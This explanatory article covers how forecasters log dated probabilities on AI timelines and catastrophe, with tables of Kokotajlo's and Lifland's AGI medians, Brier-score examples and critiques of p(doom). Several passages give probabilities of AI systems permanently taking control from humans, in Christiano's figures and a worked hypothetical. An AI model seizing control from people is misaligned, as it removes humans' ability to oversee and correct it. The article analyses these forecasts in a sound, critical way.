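# Personal belief logs and dated probability updates on AI risk

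## Dated credences: what people record and where they record it

A belief log is a dated series of the probabilities, or credences, that one person gives on the same question. People keep such logs about elections, their health and their own deadlines. AI researchers and forecasters mostly record when they expect AI to reach a stated level of ability and how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe. Some publish every revision. Others give a number once in an interview and never revisit it, or keep the series in a private file.

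One example is Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), in which Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, gave about a 15% chance that AI systems will be able to do all of AI research and development by the start of 2029, down from about 25% at the beginning of the year. He drew on figures from METR, a research group that measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI systems complete half the time. That length had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, and Greenblatt expected about 170 days per doubling over the next two years. In his faster scenario, AI systems would need to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. He gave that pace about a one in four chance, and thought the remaining steps to full automation would probably take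 well over another year.

In the spring of 2026 he returned to the question in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) and put his credence for the same deadline, the end of 2028, at a bit below 30%. Comparing the two entries shows why his credence changed as well as by how much. The doubling time for 2025 had come out at roughly three and a half months, and two rounds of new models had beaten his expectations. He also found a mistake in his earlier post. He had expected AI systems to handle software tasks about four times longer when the results were easy to check than on METR's tests, and the ratio now looked closer to twenty. Nobody could have found that error if he had written in 2025 only that AGI (artificial general intelligence) seemed further off than before.

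The 25% comes from the same 2025 post as the 15%, where Greenblatt describes what he "was thinking" at the start of that year, so judging by that post alone, it is a recollection. He also calls his guesses "reflectively unstable", meaning that more thought could shift them without any new facts. Some of the difference between 15% and 30% may come from such shifts.

A timeline is one person's probability distribution over the date a stated AI milestone arrives, and Greenblatt's probabilities for different years are points on his. People usually quote a timeline by its median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely. At the start of 2025, his median was the start of 2033. He later cut his probability of arrival by then to 45%, which moved the median later, though he named no new date. The mode is the most likely year, and it often falls earlier than the median because the distribution has a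 long tail toward later dates. Someone can think 2029 likelier than any other year and still have a median of 2034, so "my timeline is 2029" is ambiguous unless the speaker says which statistic they mean.

P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions vary, and a figure without one means little. The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger's estimate is usable as a log entry because it specifies an outcome and a deadline. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had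 told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", an estimate that specifies neither.

### Scoring an entry

A forecast question resolves when someone settles it as true or false. Greenblatt's question resolves at the end of 2028, though someone will have to decide what counts as full automation. A p(doom) with no deadline can never resolve as false, and if it resolves as true, there may be no survivors to record the result.

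Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, but the Brier score can be calculated for any number of them. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it didn't).

Suppose someone forecasts in January a 90% chance that a company releases its new model by June, a 70% chance that the model breaks a certain benchmark record, and a 20% chance that a regulator delays the release. The model comes out in May without a delay and doesn't break the record. The squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which average 0.18. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so 0.18 is a modest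 success. Nearly all of the score comes from the benchmark forecast. If that forecast had also been 90%, the score would have been 0.29, worse than always answering 50%.

The same calculation works for Greenblatt. If full automation hasn't arrived by the start of 2029, his 15% forecast scores 0.02 and his later one, rounded up to 30%, scores 0.09. If it has arrived, they score 0.72 and 0.49, but a single question is very little to judge a forecaster on in either case.

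### Where people keep their numbers

The simplest log is a private spreadsheet. Benjamin Congdon, a blogger who has kept one for several years, follows three rules. Each prediction has a date, after which he may not edit it. It states an outcome and a numerical probability. It also has a yes-or-no criterion, and if the result is unclear, he marks the prediction "ambiguous" and leaves it out of the scoring. By late 2022 he had 215 resolved predictions for that year, and his calibration curve showed that things he had called 60 to 70% likely happened only about half the time.

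Congdon's rules fix the date, wording and probability of each prediction, but only he enforces them. He also grades himself, and "ambiguous" is a convenient label for an awkward miss. He finds it easier to use that label than to pick the self-serving answer, which is only partly reassuring. For the first year or two he hid his old percentages until he had resolved each question, so that they wouldn't sway him. He stopped because the hidden column made new entries cumbersome and he had rarely felt any bias. He did notice a prediction influencing his behaviour. He had given a high probability to writing more than twelve blog posts in 2022, had written eleven with few weeks left, and admits that this was part of why he wrote the post describing the spreadsheet. This problem mostly disappears for someone predicting world events, but less so for someone at an AI company forecasting the company's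 own progress.

PredictionBook lets people log predictions on a website instead of in a spreadsheet. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) announced it that October in *Track your calibration*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. He expected users to have trouble finding good short-term predictions and continuing when the results were discouraging, and he hoped they would challenge one another to put disagreements on the record. The site dates each entry. Entries can be private or public, and other people can add their own probabilities to public ones, as the blog post *Calibrating our Confidence* describes. The site accepted only whole percentages, so an entry of 100% stood for anything above 99.5%, and someone who put an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand could not record that probability.

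The site's heaviest user was the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who joined in July 2010. In *Prediction Markets*, he splits a prediction into a specification, a due date and a probability, and finds the specification by far the hardest. He found that most beliefs aren't falsifiable as they stand, and that even concrete ones are hard to pin down. He therefore imagines a rival who grew up with opposite politics and distrusts him as much as he distrusts them, and words the prediction so that this rival would look foolish disputing the result. "The globe will warm by 1℉" fails this test because the rival will ask where, by when and on whose measurement. The prediction passes if it specifies an average rise of at least 1.0℉ according to the next report of the UN's climate panel.

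The public record was also thin. At one count, Gwern had entered more than 1,600 of the site's roughly 4,250 predictions. He copied in others from elsewhere, including some from WrongTomorrow, a registry of pundits' predictions. WrongTomorrow's moderators fell behind and its owner eventually switched off the server, which is a risk for any log kept on someone else's website.

Fatebook, built by the charity Sage, is designed to reduce upkeep. The user types a question, sets a date, and later gets an email asking whether the answer is yes, no or ambiguous. The software draws the calibration chart and calculates the Brier score. Entries are private by default, but users can share them with colleagues or everyone, and can export them all to a spreadsheet. Fatebook has the same weakness as Congdon, in that the person who made the forecast also decides whether it came true.

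A yearly post is less convenient but has an audience. The author publishes a list of predictions with probabilities in January and scores all of them a year later. Readers see the wording before the outcomes. Beeminder, which makes a goal-tracking tool, reproduces the calibration graph from blogger Scott Alexander's 2019 list, which shows he was somewhat underconfident but close to the ideal line. A yearly list doesn't record what the author thought between one January and the next, and it tends to leave little room for reasons.

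Quarterly updates give the reasons much more space. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the fullest published series of timelines, said in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it tentatively planned to publish one every three months. The update defines its milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It attributes the changes in the forecasts to new models, a new version of METR's measurements, and changes to some of the forecasters' own assumptions. A reader who sees only the final dates can't tell how much of a change came from events in the world and how much from changes to the model. The next update, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was late because of other publications and the work of changing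 and documenting the model.

For most public figures, the only log of their estimates is a list that someone else compiled. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that puts researchers, executives and bloggers in one column, with Russian roulette and shark attacks for comparison. Each percentage links to its source, and PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. The list's main weakness is its dating. According to a note, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, "recently" said "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes for humanity and "earlier" mentioned 10%. Axios gives his estimate of extinction as 10 to 20%. Without dates, readers can't tell whether he changed his mind or was answering different questions. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a similar collection that relies heavily on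 a database by the researcher Michael Aird, is labelled an incomplete early draft.

### What people expect from a log

Three claims about belief logs each need their own evidence: that a log preserves what a person believed, that it improves the person's judgment, and that it lets others check. A log can do one of these things and fail at the others, but enthusiasts tend to treat them as one claim.

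Whether a log preserves beliefs that memory would distort can be tested by comparing the probabilities people remember giving with the ones they wrote down at the time. Congdon calls his list of wrong predictions a hedge against hindsight bias, the tendency to remember having expected an outcome more than one did. Gwern's example is Standard & Poor's 2011 downgrade of the US government's credit rating. He had given it a 5% probability, and with that figure in front of him he couldn't agree with the commentators who found it obvious afterwards.

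Improvement is harder to show. Congdon's curve describes how he did in 2022, but telling whether the spreadsheet made him better would require a comparison over time or with similar people who kept no log. An analysis of PredictionBook and Metaculus records, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, suggests that newer and less dedicated users are prone to overconfidence, but practice may not explain the difference. Gwern believes that thousands of entries helped his calibration. He started out overconfident on predictions of 95% and above and underconfident between 60% and 90%. But he calls the lessons subjective impressions and says he noticed no help with keeping resolutions.

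Congdon finds that he learns most from predictions that resolve within weeks or months, because over a year so much else changes that he can't tell what lesson to draw. AI timelines run for years or decades, so someone who wants to improve by forecasting them probably has to log smaller questions as well, such as next quarter's benchmark results.

Other people can check a prediction only if it is published, worded in a way both sides accept, and given a time-stamp the author can't alter. Gwern once suspected that the administrators of a Bitcoin forum were deleting discussions of the drug market Silk Road, so he registered a prediction that a particular thread would disappear, and it did. This was much more convincing than an accusation made afterwards would have been. A private spreadsheet can help its owner remember past estimates, but outsiders can't use it to check them.

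Some of the reasons people give for recording predictions are more mundane. In *Concrete benefits of making predictions*, a developer of Fatebook credits the habit with making team discussions of project timelines, hiring and strategy clearer. The claim comes from someone who builds a prediction tool, but it is plausible, and the benefit doesn't require anyone to become a better forecaster.

Keeping a log also has drawbacks. Gwern found that some predictions took seconds and others considerable research. Congdon doesn't publish his, partly because he makes them so often that a public list would be a pain to keep up to date, and partly because he would "rather spend my weirdness points elsewhere", meaning that people will tolerate only so much odd behaviour. Publishing a probability of human extinction seems much odder than publishing probabilities about one's own deadlines. Inside an AI lab,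 as Axios puts it, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear roughly what they would hear if Boeing's head of safety quoted the same odds before takeoff.

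## What a recorded probability of catastrophe refers to

A person recording a probability of AI catastrophe has to specify the event, the time frame and any conditions the estimate assumes. She also has to specify whether the number is her inside view, which rests on her own argument alone, or her all-things-considered view, which also accounts for other people's opinions and the chance that her argument is wrong. Two entries are comparable only if they match on all of these points, and most published figures leave at least one unspecified.

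The event a probability refers to causes the most confusion. "Doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control to others, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. If AI systems took over and kept most people alive, someone who means loss of control would call it doom and someone who means extinction would not. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, defines disasters by the number of deaths instead. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters that range from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, so the upper bound depends on the deadline as well as the event.

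The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much. Some people give the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and others give the overall chance, which also depends on whether and when AGI arrives. A less obvious condition is how hard people try to prevent the catastrophe.

Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. He considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Within a week, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restated the claim as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Because ">10%" gives only a lower bound, an estimate of 25% next year wouldn't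 show whether Hubinger had become more worried or had thought 25% all along.

### The same beliefs in different words

Suppose a researcher, Marta, thinks there is a one in three chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2040. If it does, she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI permanently takes control from humans. If that happens, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the takeover kills at least a tenth of humanity and a 30% chance that it kills everyone. For simplicity, assume that a takeover would follow AGI within weeks and that AI kills people on this scale only through a takeover.

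| Question | Marta's answer |
|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by the end of 2040, will AI permanently take control? | 30% |
| Will AI permanently take control by the end of 2040? | 10% |
| Will AI kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2040? | 6% |
| Will AI kill everyone by the end of 2040? | 3% |

If Marta gave one interviewer a probability of 30% in January and another a probability of 3% in December, she would seem to have become ten times more optimistic, even if her views had not changed.

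All four answers reflect her inside view. Suppose colleagues she respects put the chance of a takeover, given AGI, at 6%. If she takes the simple average of their estimate and her own, her 30% becomes 18%, which lowers her 10% to 6% and her 3% to 1.8%.

The overall figure also changes when her timeline does. If she sees new models and decides that AGI by 2040 is twice as likely as she thought, her 10% becomes 20%, although she is no more pessimistic about what AGI would do. Someone who logged only the overall figure couldn't tell whether they had changed their mind about the timeline or about the danger of AGI.

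### Paul Christiano's numbers

In the spring of 2023, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on language model alignment, gave different probabilities for different outcomes. On a podcast, he spoke of maybe a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after human-level AI and maybe a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead (Fortune, 2023). That March, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had already listed his estimate as 10 to 20%. It listed Holden Karnofsky's as 50% "on a somewhat related question".

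Some listeners misread the podcast figures, so Christiano published a fuller set, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

- **AI takeover: 22%.** This is 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build.
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** Takeover accounts for 11%, and other causes during the upheaval, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9%.
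- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.** This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

His 46% and his 20% overlap. If we take his sums at face value, 26 of the 46 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI is built. A journalist looking for his p(doom) could accurately quote 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%.

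Even this careful list is imprecise in places. By "most" Christiano meant more than half, so his 20% isn't a probability of extinction. He labeled the 9% as extra extinction risk, but when a reader asked about it he conceded that he had been imprecise. Another reader noticed that dividing 11% by 22% doesn't give the share of takeovers that kill most people, because the 11% has a ten-year limit and the 22% has none. Christiano replied that he expected nearly all the takeover risk to fall within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish the two. The ten years also start from an event with no date, so comparing his figures with Hubinger's requires a timeline for that event.

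The figures assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. In the discussion that followed, Christiano said he would put the probability of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% with no effort to prevent it, compared with his estimate of 15%. He also doubted that "no effort" is a fully coherent scenario, since companies want products they can control.

He also told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 50%, 66% or 33% on different days with no new evidence.

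### The case against such numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic to accept a probability in only three ways. She can show how often similar events have happened, derive the probability from a model they both trust, or point to her forecasting record. They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

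An AI catastrophe has no clear reference class, the set of similar cases used to estimate a probability. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Tetlock has defended looser classes for political events. No country had left the eurozone as of 2015, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it. They admit that AI differs from other cases only in degree, since there is never a single correct reference class. Their argument therefore supports a very wide range of estimates,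 but it doesn't show that every number is equally good.

There is no accepted theory for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. By contrast, scientists can partly calculate the extinction risk from asteroid impacts. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest attempts for AI assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and even a correct estimate of that amount would not show whether humans would lose control.

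This leaves judgment, and judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people trained in forecasting methods, tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, though they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons contained much the same speculation that anyone engages in about superintelligent machines. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that pooling hunches produces only another baseless number.

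**The calibration of extinction forecasts can't be checked.** Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions does little to support such a forecast. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, her election record would be no reason to believe her. The extinction forecast itself will never produce a useful score either. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2040 and another gives 0.1%. If humanity is still here in 2041, that favours the second person by only 0.999 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1.

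Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a habit of overestimating small risks is undetectable in practice. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. On a question with a true probability p below 1%, that forecaster's Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)² on average. Only one question in a hundred is that unlikely in their setup, so the average gap across all questions is about 0.0000003, while the score on each question varies by about 0.3 through luck. They conclude that it would take around a trillion forecasts from each person to identify the better forecaster with 95% confidence.

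That figure assumes the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events and most of the luck cancels out. On the same assumptions, about 80,000 questions would be enough, or roughly a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. A dedicated forecaster could answer a thousand. So we could in principle detect whether someone exaggerates small risks, although a good score on rare events in general wouldn't show skill at judging extinction by AI.

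Some people who give these numbers agree that they are guesses. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, whose figures have changed over the years, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him using the same phrase earlier about his own estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over.

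### Replies

In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, the host responded to Narayanan and Kapoor by accusing them of getting the basics of Bayesian epistemology wrong. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures a person's degree of belief, so it applies to one-off events as well as to dice. The accusation is mostly wrong, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. Their objection, which they call empirical, is that existing AI estimates are unreliable and lack justification.

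The Bayesian point explains why people have credences about extinction even if they never write them down. A thirty-year-old who pays into a pension, or leaves a good job to work on AI safety, is acting on some rough view of the odds. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, but also that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Someone who rejects 1% and finds 10% reasonable has a credence, even if it's vague.

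Giving probabilities as numbers can also reveal implications that the person may not have noticed. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave his p(doom) on the same podcast as about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 as at least 9%. A reader pointed out that, if extinction counts as doom, these figures imply that at least three quarters of his p(doom) is extinction by 2050, which leaves little room for later catastrophes or for takeovers that people survive. The corresponding share in Christiano's figures is below half. Buterin may well believe what his numbers imply, but if he doesn't, the calculation reveals a mistake that would have stayed hidden if he had only said he was fairly worried.

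Vague words often express the same guess a number would. When an interviewer for CBS asked Hinton in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he joked that it was between 0 and 100% and settled on "not inconceivable", as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* records. That phrase fits one in a million and one in three equally well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. People could see how unusual her optimism was only because she gave the number, though Narayanan and Kapoor take her remark as proof that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways.

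*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) also defends probabilities for long-run and unique events, including in policy. Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, disclosed in it where she worked. A summary of the paper lists accountability as one benefit, because a record shows who consistently predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to log forecasts about AI progress, but it doesn't answer the complaint about extinction, because those forecasts can't be checked against results.

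### A log entry and a policy input

Extinction by AI has no close reference class and no accepted theory, and nobody can score forecasts of it in a way that separates good forecasters from bad ones. One person's 10% estimate is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their conclusion at governments. A government that restricts people's freedom, such as by banning open releases of AI models, owes them a justification that they could reasonably accept, and an expert's hunch isn't one. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity and think it may help companies and other private decision makers. Their own policy views are open to a similar challenge. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how, if the risk is so hard to estimate, they could be confident that restricting AI development is likely to increase it.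 They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a defensible rule for governments but doesn't make the risk smaller.

An entry of 10% in a belief log records what a person believed on a certain day, and that stays true whatever AI turns out to do. Later entries can show that they changed their mind only if the wording of the question stays the same and the change is larger than their ordinary drift. That drift can be large, as Christiano's 33% and 66% show. A reader suggested that he report his average and the range his answers usually fall in. Anyone keeping a log could do the same by answering on several days before making an entry. Without this, a move from 15% to 20% is probably just drift.

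Anyone recording a probability should also know why the speaker gave it. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* reports that Hinton told the Guardian the point of giving numbers is to convey a serious risk, since nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Either 10% or 20% serves that purpose, so a speaker who switches from one to the other between interviews may only be adapting to the audience, without having changed their estimate.

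Reasons belong in the entry as well. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters who publish to explain their process and evidence. A number alone can mislead even when it's right, as in a story Harford retells about planners at a mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to what kind of machine would supply it.

Splitting the entry also helps with scoring. Marta's 10% is a one in three chance of AGI by 2040 multiplied by a 30% chance of takeover if it comes, and people may live to see whether AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones partly for this reason, but they warn about definitions. In 2024 a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040 stood at 96%. The question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan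 and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the answer would mean little for policy.

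## Logs of AI timelines, 2018 to 2026

Forecasts of AI milestones are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, and a few forecasters have kept records for years of when they expect those milestones. The fullest log covers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. In January 2026, after several newspapers had compared the years the writers once thought most likely with their new median forecasts, Lifland listed his and Kokotajlo's past forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

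The dates are medians for AGI, which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, which only has to replace a company's software engineers. The last row of each table comes from a later source and is the January figure moved earlier by about a year and a half, the shift that the AI Futures Project announced in April 2026.

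| Kokotajlo's entry | Median | Reason or basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Metaculus answer: 30% by 2040 for human-machine intelligence parity |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Metaculus answer: 40% by 2040 |
| Nov 2020 | 2030 | About 50% that the "point of no return" comes by 2030 |
| Aug 2021 and early 2022 | 2029 | Later recollections, no reason |
| Dec 2022 | 2027 | Joined OpenAI |
| Nov 2023 to Jan 2025 (four entries) | 2027 | No change |
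| Feb 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and a slowdown in pretraining |
| Apr 2025 | 2028 | No change |
| Aug 2025 | End of 2029 | Conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| Nov 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| Jan 2026 | Dec 2030 | No reason in the entry |
| Apr 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster METR trend, strong new models |

| Lifland's entry | Median | Reason or basis |
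|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly Holden Karnofsky's view, and a suspicion that people in AI lean towards short timelines |
| Jul 2022 | 2050 | Underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| Jan 2024 | 2038 | Forgets exactly why, probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgets why, partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
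| Dec 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model, and high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering |
| Apr 2025 | 2031 | The finished model, with an allowance for its errors |
| Jul 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| Nov 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from a new model |
| Jan 2026 | Jan 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |
| Apr 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster METR trend, strong new models |

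At face value, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by 43 years between 2018 and the end of 2022, later by about three and a half years over 2025, and then earlier by a year and a half. Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2031, then to 2035, and then earlier again. The last few years of each series are much more reliable than the first few.

### How Lifland assembled the series

Kokotajlo's first two medians are Lifland's inferences. Kokotajlo started following AI around 2013, but the two men found no numbers from before 2018. That year he gave Metaculus a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040, which Lifland thinks "maybe means something like 2070 median?" A single probability doesn't determine a median. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving, given that it hasn't already, stays constant, 30% by 2040 gives a median of about 2061, and his 40% from early 2020 gives about 2047. A 2070 median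 requires the yearly chance to fall after 2040. That is reasonable, but nobody recorded whether Kokotajlo believed it.

The dates in the drop from 2050 to 2030 within a single year answer two different questions. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. The phrase roughly means the moment after which it is too late to prevent a disaster, and that moment might come before AGI exists. If he thought it would, his AGI median was later than 2030 and the drop was smaller than it looks. Cotra, whose forecasts many people in the field used as a starting point, wrote in 2022 that she wasn't totally sure what the phrase referred to.

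The list gives no cause for that drop, but a later forum comment, apparently by Kokotajlo, does. The writer remembered going through the spreadsheet behind Cotra's 2020 forecast, changing the parameters that seemed wrong, and ending up with a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and the parameters afterwards. The writer thought that playing with the model had instead shifted the intuitions.

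The two entries that give a 2029 median are recollections. The August 2021 entry rests on Kokotajlo's remark about his median "when I wrote this story", which Lifland quotes again under December 2022. In the early 2022 entry, Kokotajlo says he joined OpenAI at that time with a 2029 median. According to the December 2022 entry, he joined in late 2022 and his median dropped to 2027. The conflicting dates matter for judging whether working at OpenAI shortened his timeline. In the remark quoted under December 2022, he also says only that his timelines had "shortened somewhat". The 2027 figure seems to rest on a February 2025 post in which he said his median had been 2027 since 2022.

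The entries from November 2023 on are based on statements made around their listed dates, but they forecast different events. The November 2023 entry is Kokotajlo's median for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The April 2025 entry quotes Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which gives his median for the "intelligence explosion". An AI that can do nearly every remote job may still be worse than the top experts, so in 2023 his median for the group's current definition of AGI was probably somewhat later than 2027. If so, a stricter definition accounts for some of the apparent lengthening of his timelines during 2025.

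Lifland treated his own record more strictly. In 2020 he gave Metaculus a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI". He mentions this forecast but leaves it out of the series because his median for AGI was probably later. Including it would make his median appear to move 19 years later by 2021, to 2060. The 2060 figure is also a recollection, based on his statement that his earlier view was roughly similar to that of Holden Karnofsky, who gave about a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2060.

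When someone gave only a year, Lifland plotted the middle of it, which introduced a smaller distortion. Kokotajlo's "around 2030" from November 2025 became 2030.5, and his estimate of December 2030, given two months later, became 2030.95. The graph shows his forecast moving about five months later, but he may have only stated the same opinion more precisely.

The most serious gap is in the reasons for the changes. Between July 2022 and the middle of 2024, Lifland's median came 15 years closer, more than half of its total fall of 29 years, in two changes that he can't fully explain. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that period and many people were changing their minds, so notes written at the time would have been valuable. To his credit, he wrote "I forget" instead of inventing a plausible reason.

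### The 2025 model and its critics

The AI Futures Project published two versions of a forecasting model with *AI 2027*. Both predicted the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone than the later Automated Coder. One version estimated when AI systems would master a benchmark, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. The other extended the trend in METR's task lengths, or time horizons, until the tasks were long enough for full coding automation. Their medians were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be flawed or missing something. He added a year to get his AGI date.

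The time horizon version depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving a 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling takes less time than the last), and 10% to something slower. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. That date is the same whether AI systems start with one-minute tasks or one-hour tasks.

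In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. Much of it was about this curve, for which titotal found little support in theory or in METR's data. Lifland partly agrees about the data. He says he split the weights evenly because he expected superexponential growth but knew of little empirical support for it, and because other people disagreed. His case for the curve is mostly conceptual. He argues that an AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length has no time horizon in the ordinary sense, so the curve must eventually go to infinity, and that it would be strange if it did so without speeding up first. He also thinks getting from hundred-year to five-hundred-year tasks takes fewer new skills than getting from one minute to five.

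This argument supports a superexponential curve at some point, but it is little help in estimating when the speed-up starts or how strong it is. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree widely about what time horizon an automated coder needs.

On AXRP he says titotal made some good points and that the group adjusted the model because of them. He rejects other technical objections and nearly all of titotal's arguments against the value of such forecasts. He also thinks the framing was too dismissive. He credits Peter Johnson, who pointed out problems with the model before titotal but didn't write a long post about them.

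In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033. He attributes the change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", apparently a reference to METR's finding that summer that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The entry doesn't name a critic, but the critique was one cause of the revision. He doesn't say how much each cause contributed, so the size of the critique's effect is unknown. His April estimate had already allowed for mistakes of this kind, so it included some of the correction.

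AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model it replaced, in significant part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The new model still gave more weight to superexponential growth, an assumption that critics had attacked. Lifland put about 90% on it, with a wide range for its strength.

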